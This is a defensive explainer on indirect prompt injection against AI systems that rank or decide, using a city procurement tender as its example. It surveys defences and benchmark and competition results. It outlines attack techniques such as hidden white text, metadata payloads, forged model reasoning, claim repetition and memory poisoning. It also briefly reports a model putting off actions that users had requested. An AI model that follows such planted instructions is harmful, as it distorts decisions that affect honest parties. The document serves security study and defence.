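# Trusted sources and prompt injection in AI systems that make decisions

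## What an AI decision-maker reads and why that is a security problem

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces the text likely to follow. Someone with no authority over the system writes text that the system will read, and the model treats that text as an instruction. Organisations now connect these models to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, and some use them to make or prepare decisions. An AI decision-maker is any AI system whose output decides a matter or is the proposal a person uses to decide it.

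An AI system that makes decisions usually has to read what outsiders write, because it can't decide on an application without reading it. Suppose a city invites bids for a contract and five companies respond. The city's AI ranks the bids, and a procurement officer approves or changes the ranking. The AI reads the city's procurement rules, the companies' entries in an official register, the bids with their attachments, and the results of a web search on each bidder. Each company supplies part of this material and would gain if it could use it to steer the ranking in its favor.

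### One stream of text

Before the model runs, an ordinary program assembles a single text, called the context, from the operator's rules (the system prompt), the user's request, the documents and any search results. Developers handle these as separate messages, each labeled with the speaker's role. According to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*, a template then converts the messages into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model operates on, with special markers where one speaker stops and another starts. The model continues that sequence. If the marker that opens the model's own turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

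A few marker tokens in a very long input separate the city's rules from a bidder's brochure. AI companies train models to rank text by these markers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users carry different levels of authority. Text that a tool retrieves, such as a web page, ranks below all of these, and the model should use it as information but never follow it as an instruction. However, models learn this ranking in training, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

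*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how models internally represent the role of a piece of text. The researchers wrapped identical text in different role labels and trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of a model's private reasoning scored 85 per cent as "reasoning" under the correct labels, 83 per cent with no labels, and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's. The scores therefore depended almost entirely on the style of the passages. This case study used one open model, gpt-oss-20b, though a check on further models, with user-style text placed inside a tool result, was consistent with it. In the tender, the model could therefore give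 a sentence in a bid some of the procurement officer's authority if it sounds like the officer.

### From output to action

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can cause an action such as a payment or a message. The context lists the available tools. To use one, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and the values to pass to it. An ordinary program, called the runtime, carries out the request and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context, and this repeats until it writes a final answer.

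*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something in the world. The city's register lookup and web search are of the first kind, and a tool that publishes the ranking or e-mails the bidders would be of the second. Retrieval is riskier than it looks, because each result joins the same stream and every later step depends on the whole stream. A line on a web page that the system reads early on can therefore alter an e-mail it sends at the end.

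Security researchers mostly worry about the tools that change things. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) treat a chatbot's harmful sentence as a failure of content and an agent's harmful act as a failure of authorisation, and they study the acts. This distinction fits an AI decision-maker badly because the ranking it produces is itself the act. Even if the city removed every tool that sends, pays or publishes from its system, a bidder could still benefit by moving from third place to first.

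### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection can be direct, where the attacker types into the system, or indirect, where the attacker's text is in material that the system reads while working, such as a web page or an attachment.

The term "prompt injection" is older than the second variety. Simon Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside published examples. Goodside had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a passage that contained an instruction to do something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when the request warned that the passage might contain a trick. Willison saw this as a security hole because developers were building products the same way, by joining their own instructions to a stranger's text. Three days later, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote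 work, and users promptly got it to repeat nonsense.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) placed instructions in sources that an AI system was likely to retrieve, so the attacker didn't need to talk to the model. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The user in such an attack is innocent, and the attacker may never have touched the system. They also warned that such text could produce wrong summaries of documents or hide particular sources, which is close to what a dishonest bidder would want. The five bidders upload files but have no login to the city's AI, so any injection from them is indirect.

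An AI system can mistakenly follow a request in the text it is processing even when the writer means no harm. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) instructed an e-mail assistant running on a small Microsoft model to summarise messages and ignore any requests in them. When a message from a colleague planning a team event asked the reader to confirm receipt, the assistant sent the confirmation. A polite request in a bid's covering letter could cause the same error.

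### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by inserting whatever a visitor types into a form directly into a command, so a visitor who types the right characters can end the data early and begin a new command. The remedy is the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a blank in it, and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's text goes into the blank. The database then treats the text as a value, whatever it contains.

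This works because SQL has a grammar, so a parser can determine whether each character belongs to the command or to a value. Narisetty and colleagues group SQL injection with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting as earlier flaws in which data could control what a program did. They observe that engineers fixed these flaws by imposing structure, after attempts to recognise malicious input had failed.

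Natural language has no grammar that marks commands off from data. "Bidders must submit three years of audited accounts" is a command in the procurement rules, but a bidder who quotes it to introduce the accounts is only reporting the requirement. The difference depends on who is addressing whom and with what authority. Developers also train models to follow instructions, which may appear anywhere in a model's input.

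Role markers don't supply the missing grammar, because the model processes all the marked passages by the same mechanism, whereas a database handles the value inserted into a query separately from the query itself. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". In 2022, Willison had hoped for a model that took instructions and data as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered one, and that injection through its data input still worked. By April 2023, Willison considered the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

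Zverev and colleagues turned the missing boundary into a number. They take a task with some data and add a small harmless probe, for instance a question about what a group of crows is called. The probe goes once into the instructions and once into the data. A telltale word, here "murder", reveals whether the model carried out the probe or merely processed it. The score is then

separation = (cases where the word appears with the probe in the instructions and does not appear with the probe in the data) ÷ (all cases where the word appears with the probe in the instructions).

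A model scores 1 for separation if it never acts on commands in its data, and close to 0 if it does not distinguish data from instructions. No model tested on a set of 9,160 items reached high separation. Neither careful prompting nor further training solved the problem without making the models less useful, and sometimes they did not help at all. These scores are out of date because they come from 2024 models answering single requests. Newer models resist familiar kinds of injected commands far better. In an agent test by Ye and colleagues, most models obeyed a plain injected command in at most 2 per cent of trials. When the researchers added forged reasoning that justified obeying the command, written to resemble the model's own, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent. The models therefore seem to resist plain commands more by recognising known attacks than by keeping data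 separate from instructions.

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. David C regards language models as inherently confusable deputies. In his view, designers can lower the risk and limit the damage, but should perhaps not use a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

### Who can write what

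Whether a defence works depends on what is trusted and what the attacker can do. Security researchers call a statement of these assumptions a threat model. In the usual threat model for indirect injection, the operator's rules, the user, the model, the runtime and any defence the operator has installed are trusted, but whatever the tools bring back is not. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that an adversary may have written any of this material, and the agent cannot tell from the text alone whether one did. The attacker can write to at least one source that the system will read, but cannot alter the model, its training or the runtime. Narisetty and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the full design, including the defence, while Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker has only public knowledge of the common types of defence and can see whether an attempt succeeds.

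In the tender example, we assume that companies file some of their own details in the register and that the registrar checks only some of what they file.

| Input | Who can write to it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's rules for the AI | City staff and their supplier | Trusted |
| The officer's request | The procurement officer | Trusted, unless the officer pastes in text from elsewhere |
| Procurement rules | City staff with editing rights | Trusted only if the city controls the file and its route into the system |
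| Company register | The registrar, and each company for its own filings | Mixed within a single entry |
| Bids and attachments | Each bidder, and third parties whose certificates or references he encloses | Untrusted |
| Web search results | Anyone who can publish a page, including bidders and their rivals | Untrusted |

The register is hard to classify because the city can be certain that an entry comes from the official register, yet the bidder may have written the text in it. Web search is simpler, since the city could stop using it. On the scale that Kim and colleagues use for input trust, the system would then move from arbitrary outside data to a predefined set of outside sources. It would still have to read the bids, which come from the people with the most to gain. This threat model assumes that the user is honest, so it does not cover an official who colludes with a bidder.

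### How tests measure attacks

Much of this research relies on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment with four simulated workplaces (an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank) and 97 legitimate tasks. Within each workplace, every legitimate task is paired with every attacker's goal, which gives 629 security cases. Ordinary code then checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the user's task or the attacker's goal was accomplished. *AgentDojo* does not use a language model as judge because an injection might hijack the judge too.

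This produces three measures. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

A low attack success rate means little by itself, because an agent that does nothing cannot be hijacked into doing harm. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, but the model often put off financial actions that the user had requested in vague terms. The test became informative only after the researchers instructed the model to act without asking for clarification. Debenedetti and colleagues reported a related effect in 2024, when weaker models looked safer partly because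 they also failed at the attacker's task.

The number of attempts matters too, so *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also measures the share of cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where the attack success rate was 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63.0 per cent after a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99 per cent of the time, so some cases were evidently much harder to attack than others.

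AgentDojo's checks suit actions such as a transfer to the wrong account. A ranking is harder to score because competent officers may disagree about the right order. For the tender, a tester could run the same five bids with and without planted text and count how often the text changes the order. The tester would first need to repeat the run without planted text several times, because a model's output can vary even without an attack.

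Most published tests have used a fixed set of attacks, written before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker designs an attack with knowledge of the defence, or at least revises it based on what fails. *AutoDojo* automates this revision by having a language model use the record of earlier attempts to write a new attack, test it and repeat the process. The adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke twelve defences, most of them at success rates above 90 per cent, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

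A bidder sees only one ranking per tender, so he has less to learn from than the attacker in *AutoDojo*. But if he can guess which model the city uses, he can test attacks on his own copy of the set-up as often as he likes. The wording of the officer's request also affects the bidder's chances. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the action up to the documents than when the user specified it. An instruction injected into a bid is therefore less likely to work if the officer asks for a ranking on stated criteria and weights than if the officer asks the system to read the files and do what they require.

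## Restricting inputs to trusted sources

An organisation that can't rely on a model to ignore outsiders' instructions can try to keep outsiders' text away from it. It might let the system read only documents that its staff have chosen, websites on an approved list, or messages from senders whose identity it has verified. Where it has to accept outsiders' text, it can give official records priority over that text, or convert the text into numbers and choices from a fixed list before the model that makes the decision sees it. In the tender, each measure protects some of the material, and the bids are the hardest to protect.

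### Closed document collections

A system with a closed collection reads only a fixed set of documents that the organisation's staff put in place. *GuidaPA* (2026) describes a chatbot for two of the online services run by Italy's Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy, which telecoms and radio companies use to file requests and pay fees. The developers trained it only on these services' public manuals and answers to common questions. To plant an instruction in this material, an outsider would have to get it past the people who maintain the manuals.

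The restriction suits this chatbot because it only explains procedures, and public officers still review the companies' requests by hand. A system that helped decide those requests would have to read them.

A closed collection stops being limited to trusted sources when someone with editing rights adds an outsider's document, for instance by saving a supplier's brochure in the folder that holds the procurement rules. The collection can also go out of date. If the city raises the minimum turnover for bidders and nobody replaces the old rules, the AI will apply the wrong threshold even without an attacker.

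In the tender, the city can restrict its procurement rules to trusted sources, but it can't do the same for bids, because a bidder's price, timetable and proposed method exist only in the bid. If the city refused every source that a bidder can write to, it would have only the five bidders' names and no basis for ranking them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) identifies the same difficulty in research funding, where the applicant's submission is the document that an attacker controls.

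*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is a defence that lets an agent use a sensitive value, such as a payee's account number, only if the value appears in a source that the system has reason to trust. In one test, the user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, an unsigned file that anyone might have written, so ROPE blocked the payment. It would have blocked a fraudster's account number for the same reason. In the test runs without an attack, 215 of 411 tasks failed, and ROPE had blocked an action in 96 of those. In 83 of the 96, the legitimate value came only from text that an attacker could have written.

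### Approved sites and cached pages

An allow-list is a fixed list of the only sources a system may read. For web access, the entries are usually domains, such as that of the company register. An ordinary program checks each requested address against the list before fetching the page. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows the settings screen where a developer can list the domains that Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, may access and limit the types of request it may send them.

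A list can also be specific to one task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes such a design for the AI agent in Google's browser. A separate component, which receives no untrusted web content, decides which sites are relevant to the user's request. The agent may read some of these sites, and may click and type only on those that the component has also approved for action. If a page embeds a frame from an unlisted site, such as an advertisement, Chrome does not pass the frame's content to the model. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent may both read and act.

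Hiding unlisted frames removes the advertisement but not the customer review. A browser can recognise an embedded frame by its separate address, but a review stored by the shop comes from the shop's own address, like the rest of the page. Parker lists user reviews among the places where injections can appear. So a city that approves a trade association's website also approves whatever strangers can post in the site's comment section.

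OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a link to an approved domain can still lead to an attacker's site, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors. Strict lists of approved domains also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through. OpenAI instead checks whether an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded the exact address. If it has, the agent may fetch the page automatically. If not, the agent has to find another source or the user sees a warning.

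OpenAI built this check to stop attackers from tricking a model into requesting an address that contains private data, which they could then read in the server's log. An address that the crawler had already found is unlikely to contain one user's private data. OpenAI acknowledges that the page at that address may still be false or contain an injection.

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, serves the same purpose. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It restricts browsing to cached copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off agent mode and file downloads, although users can still upload files. In organisations' accounts, administrators choose which connected apps remain available. OpenAI claims that the setting substantially reduces the risk of data theft through prompt injection,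 but does not guarantee that it will prevent all theft. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that search results may be out of date or missing, and that an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

For the tender, Lockdown Mode would make it harder for an injection to leak one bidder's price to a rival. It would do little to protect the ranking, since a stored copy of a bidder's website still contains the bidder's own text. A short allow-list would protect the ranking better. The city could replace its open web search with the courts' insolvency register and the official list of companies barred from public contracts. The system would then miss press reports about a bidder's failed projects, including accurate ones. An intruder who altered the insolvency register would still reach the system through an approved address.

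### Authenticated senders and signed documents

A digital signature ties a document to the holder of a secret key. The signer's software computes the signature from the document and the key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The check fails if even one character of the document has changed. E-mail systems can authenticate senders in a similar way. A fraudster can put a bank's name at the top of a message, but can't send it from the bank's authenticated address if the mail system checks the address properly.

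These checks establish who wrote something, but not whether the system should rely on it. Ma and colleagues give the example of a signed advertisement, whose origin is certain even though the user never asked for the advertiser's views. ROPE therefore accepts sensitive values from only three origins: the user's own request, a source that the user named and whose identity the platform can verify, and the user's own protected records.

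An authentic document can also be false. A bidder's signature shows the city that the bid came from the bidder and was not altered on the way. But the bidder itself has a reason to exaggerate its turnover or hide an instruction in an annex, and its signature will be valid even if it does both.

Signatures are more useful on documents that third parties issue. If a bank signs a guarantee for €2 million, the bidder can't change it to €5 million without invalidating the signature. If the bidder sends a scan of the guarantee, the city has only the bidder's word that the scan is faithful. Even when the city has the signed original, the issuer vouches only for what it knew on the day it signed. An auditor may have certified accounts based on false invoices, and a safety certificate may have lapsed since it was signed. The city would have to check the date and whether the issuer has withdrawn the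 document. It would also depend on the issuer to keep its signing key safe, because anyone who steals a bank's key can sign as the bank.

The officer can undo this protection with one careless request. If she tells the system to take the figures from a named bidder's e-mails, she makes that bidder a trusted source for those figures. The origin check will then pass, because the e-mails do come from the bidder.

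### Ranking sources by authority

Sources often conflict. A company might claim 200 employees in its bid when the register lists 40. Ranking sources by authority in advance determines which figure the system uses.

The city could leave this choice to the model, but a bidder could exploit that without any hidden instruction. Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim was enough to reverse the preference. Schuster devised a correction that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 per cent while keeping at least 72.5 per cent of the original preferences. Without such a correction, a bidder's claim to have 200 employees, repeated in the covering letter, the brochure and two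 annexes, might outweigh a single line in the register.

A safer design has an ordinary program rank the sources, so the model never has to weigh the bidder's figure against the official value. The program uses the company's registration number to look up the official value and passes that value to the model. It leaves out the bidder's figure or shows it to the officer as a discrepancy.

The program has to rank individual fields, because one official record can contain text by several people. Ma and colleagues describe an online shop's order history, where the shop generates the order numbers but the sellers write the product descriptions. ROPE treats only the order numbers as trusted, and if the record's format doesn't separate them from the descriptions, it treats both as untrusted. The program has to handle the mixed entries in the company register the same way.

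For the tender, the city might draw up a ranking like this:

| Fact the ranking needs | Source that prevails | What the bidder can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name and registration number | Register fields that the registrar checks | Very little |
| Insolvency proceedings | The courts' insolvency register | Very little, though the entry may lag behind events |
| Annual turnover | Accounts signed by the auditor | The records it gave the auditor |
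| Price | The bid | Everything, and rightly so |
| Proposed method of work | The bid | Everything |

The ranking helps with the first three rows, but no official source can override the bid for the last two. The ranking also puts honest bidders at risk, because an error in the register now overrides a correct statement in the bid. A company that has hired 160 people since its last filing needs a way to get the official figure corrected before the city decides.

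### Numbers and fixed choices instead of free text

The remaining control accepts the outsider's document but keeps its wording away from the model that decides. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, divide the work between two agents. A "quarantined" agent reads the untrusted text and has no power to act. A "privileged" agent chooses the actions and never sees that text. Earlier designs of this kind gave the privileged agent nothing from the untrusted material that it could reason about, which made many tasks impossible. Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined agent pass on four types of data:

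- whole numbers
- decimal numbers
- yes-or-no values
- choices from a list that the developer has written and vetted in advance

An attacker can't phrase a command as the number 7 or as an option that the developer wrote. The quarantined agent may send several such values at once, but the developer caps the length of any list because a long series of numbers could encode a message. Software enforces the types by forcing the model's output into a fixed format.

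The researchers built three agents in this way and compared each with an ordinary version. In the first, which shopped online, a quarantined agent turned every customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for how relevant it was. The privileged agent received the median of each score and the number of reviews. Attacks succeeded against the ordinary version in 31.7 per cent of cases and never against the protected one, which completed slightly more of its tasks (22.4 per cent against 21.8). The second agent arranged meetings by e-mail and received the other person's proposed times as choices from a fixed set of slots. The attack success rate fell from 63 per cent to zero, again with no loss of usefulness.

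The third agent repaired software from bug reports that any member of the public could write. Attack success fell from 98.9 per cent to zero, but the share of bugs the agent fixed also fell, from 68.3 to 45.0 per cent. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop in repairs to the loss of the reports' explanations, which matter for the repair but can't be expressed as file numbers, line numbers and bug categories. They also needed considerable testing to find a workable set of fields.

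The zeros mean that no outsider's text reached the privileged agent. The quarantined agent still reads all of it, and an attacker may cause it to return the wrong values. Jacob and colleagues state that their method does not prevent this. In the shopping test, the attacker controlled one review, so taking the median limited how far a single false score could move the result. A bid has only one author, so there are no other scores to offset a false one. If the quarantined agent reads a bid and returns "quality: 9", the bidder may have obtained that score by injection, and it would look the same as a legitimate 9.

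In one step of the bug-fixing agent, a quarantined judge that had read the bug report chose among three repair plans and could return only the number of its choice. A planning agent that had never seen the report's wording had written all three plans, so the worst a hijacked judge could do was select the poorest one. In the tender, by contrast, the options are the five companies, so choosing a number from one to five is the entire decision.

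Narrow types therefore suit facts that someone can check against the bid, such as the price in euros, the number of days to completion, or whether a guarantee is enclosed. An officer can confirm the extracted price by comparing it with the page it came from. Security researchers call such a step endorsement, meaning that an authorised person or check deliberately accepts a piece of untrusted data for one purpose. An officer can check a score for the quality of the proposed method only by reading the proposal. The city could also have bidders enter the checkable facts in a web form with typed fields, so that no model would need to extract them, but the form would have no field for an advantage that nobody foresaw.

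### How data gets its label

All these controls rely on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and who could have altered it. A provenance label must come from outside the text, because a bidder can type "official register extract" at the top of any page. In *ROPE*, an ordinary program assigns each label once, when the text arrives, using the tool that delivered the text and the verified identity the platform attached to it, but never the content. Nothing the agent later reads or writes can change the label.

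The way data arrives determines how finely the program can label it. An inbox comes divided into messages, each with its own sender. A file or web page usually comes as one block, and ROPE treats the block as untrusted unless it can trace all of the content to a verified identity, even if the user asked for the file by name. In the tender, the city's upload portal knows which company's account submitted each file, so the label is best attached there. If staff first copy all the files into a shared folder, that information may be lost.

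Converting documents into plain text also loses information. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) explains that extraction flattens a file and discards structure that might have shown why a passage should not be trusted. The program therefore has to label the file before conversion and carry the label over to the extracted text.

Developers must also decide whether to treat unlabelled data as trusted. If they don't, a forgotten label can block legitimate work, which someone will probably notice and complain about, but if they do, it can let in an outsider's text while everything appears to work. Narisetty and colleagues report that a forgotten label defaults to trusted in FIDES, a system that tracks labels through an agent's work. They regard the first assignment of labels as the foundation of the whole approach, and found it under-specified in every system they surveyed.

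A correct program can still assign the wrong label when a trusted user pastes in outside text, as Willison had already pointed out. Suppose the procurement officer copies a paragraph from a bidder's e-mail into her request. The program labels the whole request as hers, which gives the bidder's sentences her authority. In ROPE, an account number in that paragraph would count as supplied by the user. The city could give its officers a separate box for quoted material and label everything in it as untrusted, but this only works if they use the box. In a different attack, outsiders can try to forge the details a program uses to assign labels.

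The system can also corrupt labels through what it writes. Suppose it copies a bidder's claim of ten years' experience into the city's supplier file. When it reads that file for the next tender, the claim will look like the city's own record. Ma and colleagues guard against this by checking what the system writes as well as what it reads. They allow a value into a protected record only if the platform generated it or it has passed a check at least as strict as any later check that relies on that record.

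## Instructions hidden in what the system reads

The city can keep outsiders' text out of its procurement rules and take bidders' turnover from signed accounts, but its AI still has to read the bids. A dishonest bidder can therefore write an instruction into one. To change the ranking, the instruction has to get through every one of several steps.

### From planting to effect

The bidder first puts the instruction where the system will read it, such as in an annex, and uploads the file as usual. The city's software extracts the text from the file and adds it to the model's context, alongside the procurement rules and the officer's request. An attack can fail here by accident. If the software reads only the first fifty pages of each annex and the instruction is on page eighty, the model never receives it.

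The model then writes its output based on everything in the context. It might ignore the planted sentence or warn the officer about it. The attack works only if the model treats the sentence as a command. The output then changes, and the bidder moves up the ranking. In an agent, the changed output may instead be a request to send a message or make a payment, which the runtime carries out like any other.

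The person in charge of an AI agent often sees only its final answer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition that took this into account. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and gave no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. The attacker controlled the text of a marketing e-mail and had to use it to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would then see a normal-looking summary and miss the deadline.

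Attackers also had difficulty hiding the attack. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its final answer met the competition's conditions in roughly half of those cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action far less often, and its answer met the conditions in only about a quarter of those cases. An officer who reads the AI's explanation carefully therefore has some chance of noticing that something is wrong, but she can't rely on it.

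### Where the text can be

An instruction can be written in ordinary prose that anyone can read. In a bid of several hundred pages, the officer may still miss a sentence on page 240.

Invisible text is harder to notice. The bidder can set white letters on a white background, shrink the letters to almost nothing, or place them outside the visible part of the page. The officer sees a blank margin, but the software that extracts the text copies the words along with everything else. Metadata can also contain hidden instructions. Most files and web pages have fields that describe them to other software, such as a title, an author or a summary for search engines, and people rarely look at these.

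In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured how common these hiding places are. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, along with two catalogues of internet-connected servers, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They reviewed the matches and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 70 per cent were in places that a browser never displays, such as code comments, structured data for search engines, and the technical headers that a server sends ahead of a page. They then loaded the pages whose injections were in ordinary page elements. Formatting hid about 59 per cent of these injections, and 5 per cent were visible. Most of the others had disappeared since the original crawl.

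The way software prepares a page for the model also affects the attack. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing 100 of these injections and asked for summaries. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9 per cent of runs when they received plain text, and in 1.1 per cent when they received the page's full code. A model can see from the code that a passage is hidden, but in plain text the passage looks like any other sentence. The rate fell to 0.2 per cent when the models received the server's complete response, but about a quarter of those runs failed to produce a usable answer, mainly because the input was too long for some models.

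A scanned document can still contain an injection, because many current models can read words in a picture. Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots, and they can read an instruction placed in an advertisement or sidebar. In the competition, 16.2 per cent of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded when the injection was on the screen, compared with 8.9 per cent when it was in a tool result. Across all models, attempts succeeded less often through screens (3.1 per cent) than through tool results (4.8 per cent).

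The competition's scenarios placed injections in tool results, such as the body of a message or a customer's review, and, for agents that write software, in code comments and configuration files. A bidder in the tender could put an injection in a free-text field in the company register. He could also make his text look like trusted data instead of an instruction, which is a separate attack.

### Instructions that outlast the session

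A language model doesn't remember earlier sessions. Products with a memory feature let the agent save notes, which an ordinary program adds to the context in later sessions. An attacker can inject an instruction to save a particular note. If the agent follows it, the note enters later contexts even when the document that contained the instruction is no longer there.

Suppose hidden text in an annex to a company's bid leads the city's AI to save a false note that the company is a preferred supplier. The following year, a different officer runs a new tender, and the AI ranks the company's honest bid first because of the note. Checking the new bids for hidden text would find nothing, and deleting last year's bid would not delete the note. The city would need a record of which documents were in the AI's context when it saved each note, so that it could trace the false one and remove any others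 from the same source.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four demonstration attacks on AI agents that research teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

### What attackers want

An attacker may use an injection to change a judgement, trigger an action, or extract confidential data. The aim affects what the attacker needs and what traces the attack leaves.

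An attacker who wants to change a judgement needs no tools, and no unexpected payment or message appears in the logs. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,521 injections of this general kind, which tried to improve someone's standing with an AI system. Most promoted a product or content, 502 demanded positive reviews, and 48 promoted a job candidate. *Fooling AI Agents*, Khushal's forum copy of a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the first attempt the company observed to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

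*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested a case close to the tender, planting text in documents from which a model writes compliance records. The attacks succeeded in 84 to 90 per cent of cases against three small open models, in 56 per cent against OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and in 11 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Attempts to override the task outright never worked on Claude Sonnet 5, and attempts to extract data worked in only 2 per cent of cases. Other kinds of planted text must therefore have worked considerably better to bring its average to 11 per cent. The researchers used synthetic documents and did not check how accurate the records were without an attack. Even so, the results suggest that a bidder might do better with a subtle distortion than with a direct command.

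An attacker can trigger an action only if the agent has a suitable tool. The action usually leaves a record, such as an entry in a bank statement, but the victim may find it too late.

An attacker who wants secret data, such as a rival's bid before the deadline, needs an agent that can read the data and some way to get it out. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in a large public competition held in 2025, attempts to breach confidentiality succeeded 29.8 per cent of the time by indirect injection and 7.8 per cent by direct injection. On the open web, however, Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 injections that tried to extract data. This may be because an attacker who wants a particular organisation's secrets would rather send it an e-mail than wait for its agent to visit a web page, and a search of public pages would not find such e-mails.

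### Success against the models of 2025 and 2026

In a red-teaming competition, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The 2025 competition covered both direct and indirect injection. Dziemian and colleagues describe another, limited to indirect injection, which the company Gray Swan ran over three weeks with support from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. On a much smaller scale, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested multi-step attacks on agents that use a web browser. The summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues adds injections that people had put on real websites.

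| Test | Attacks | Models | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Written by almost 2,000 participants | 22 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 (about 3.4 per cent) |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Written by 464 participants | 13 | 271,588 | 8,648 (3.2 per cent) |
| *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* | Written by researchers | 2 | 140 | 0 |
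| Khodayari and colleagues | Found on the web | 13 | 5,200 | 81 (1.6 per cent) |

The averages conceal large differences between models. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. Participants could keep trying, and they eventually beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

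Attacks that worked on strong models often worked on weaker ones too. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. But none of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One attack template, with only small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A bidder who doesn't know which model the city uses could therefore develop an attack that works on the most resistant model he can get, and it would have a fair chance of working on the city's.

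These rates exaggerate the danger in one respect, because the participants saw the agent's conversation before writing their attack, knew exactly which action to trigger, and could watch how the agent responded. A real attacker would usually have to guess much of this, so Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attacks that build up over several turns. They also switched off most models' step-by-step reasoning to make the comparison fair, and the one model they tested both ways resisted somewhat better with reasoning on.

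The zero in the table comes from newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The same researchers tried to reproduce the main techniques of four earlier studies on frontier models, and all 40 attempts failed. This is evidence of progress, although 140 attempts can't rule out a low success rate. If attacks worked 2 per cent of the time, all 140 would still fail about 6 per cent of the time.

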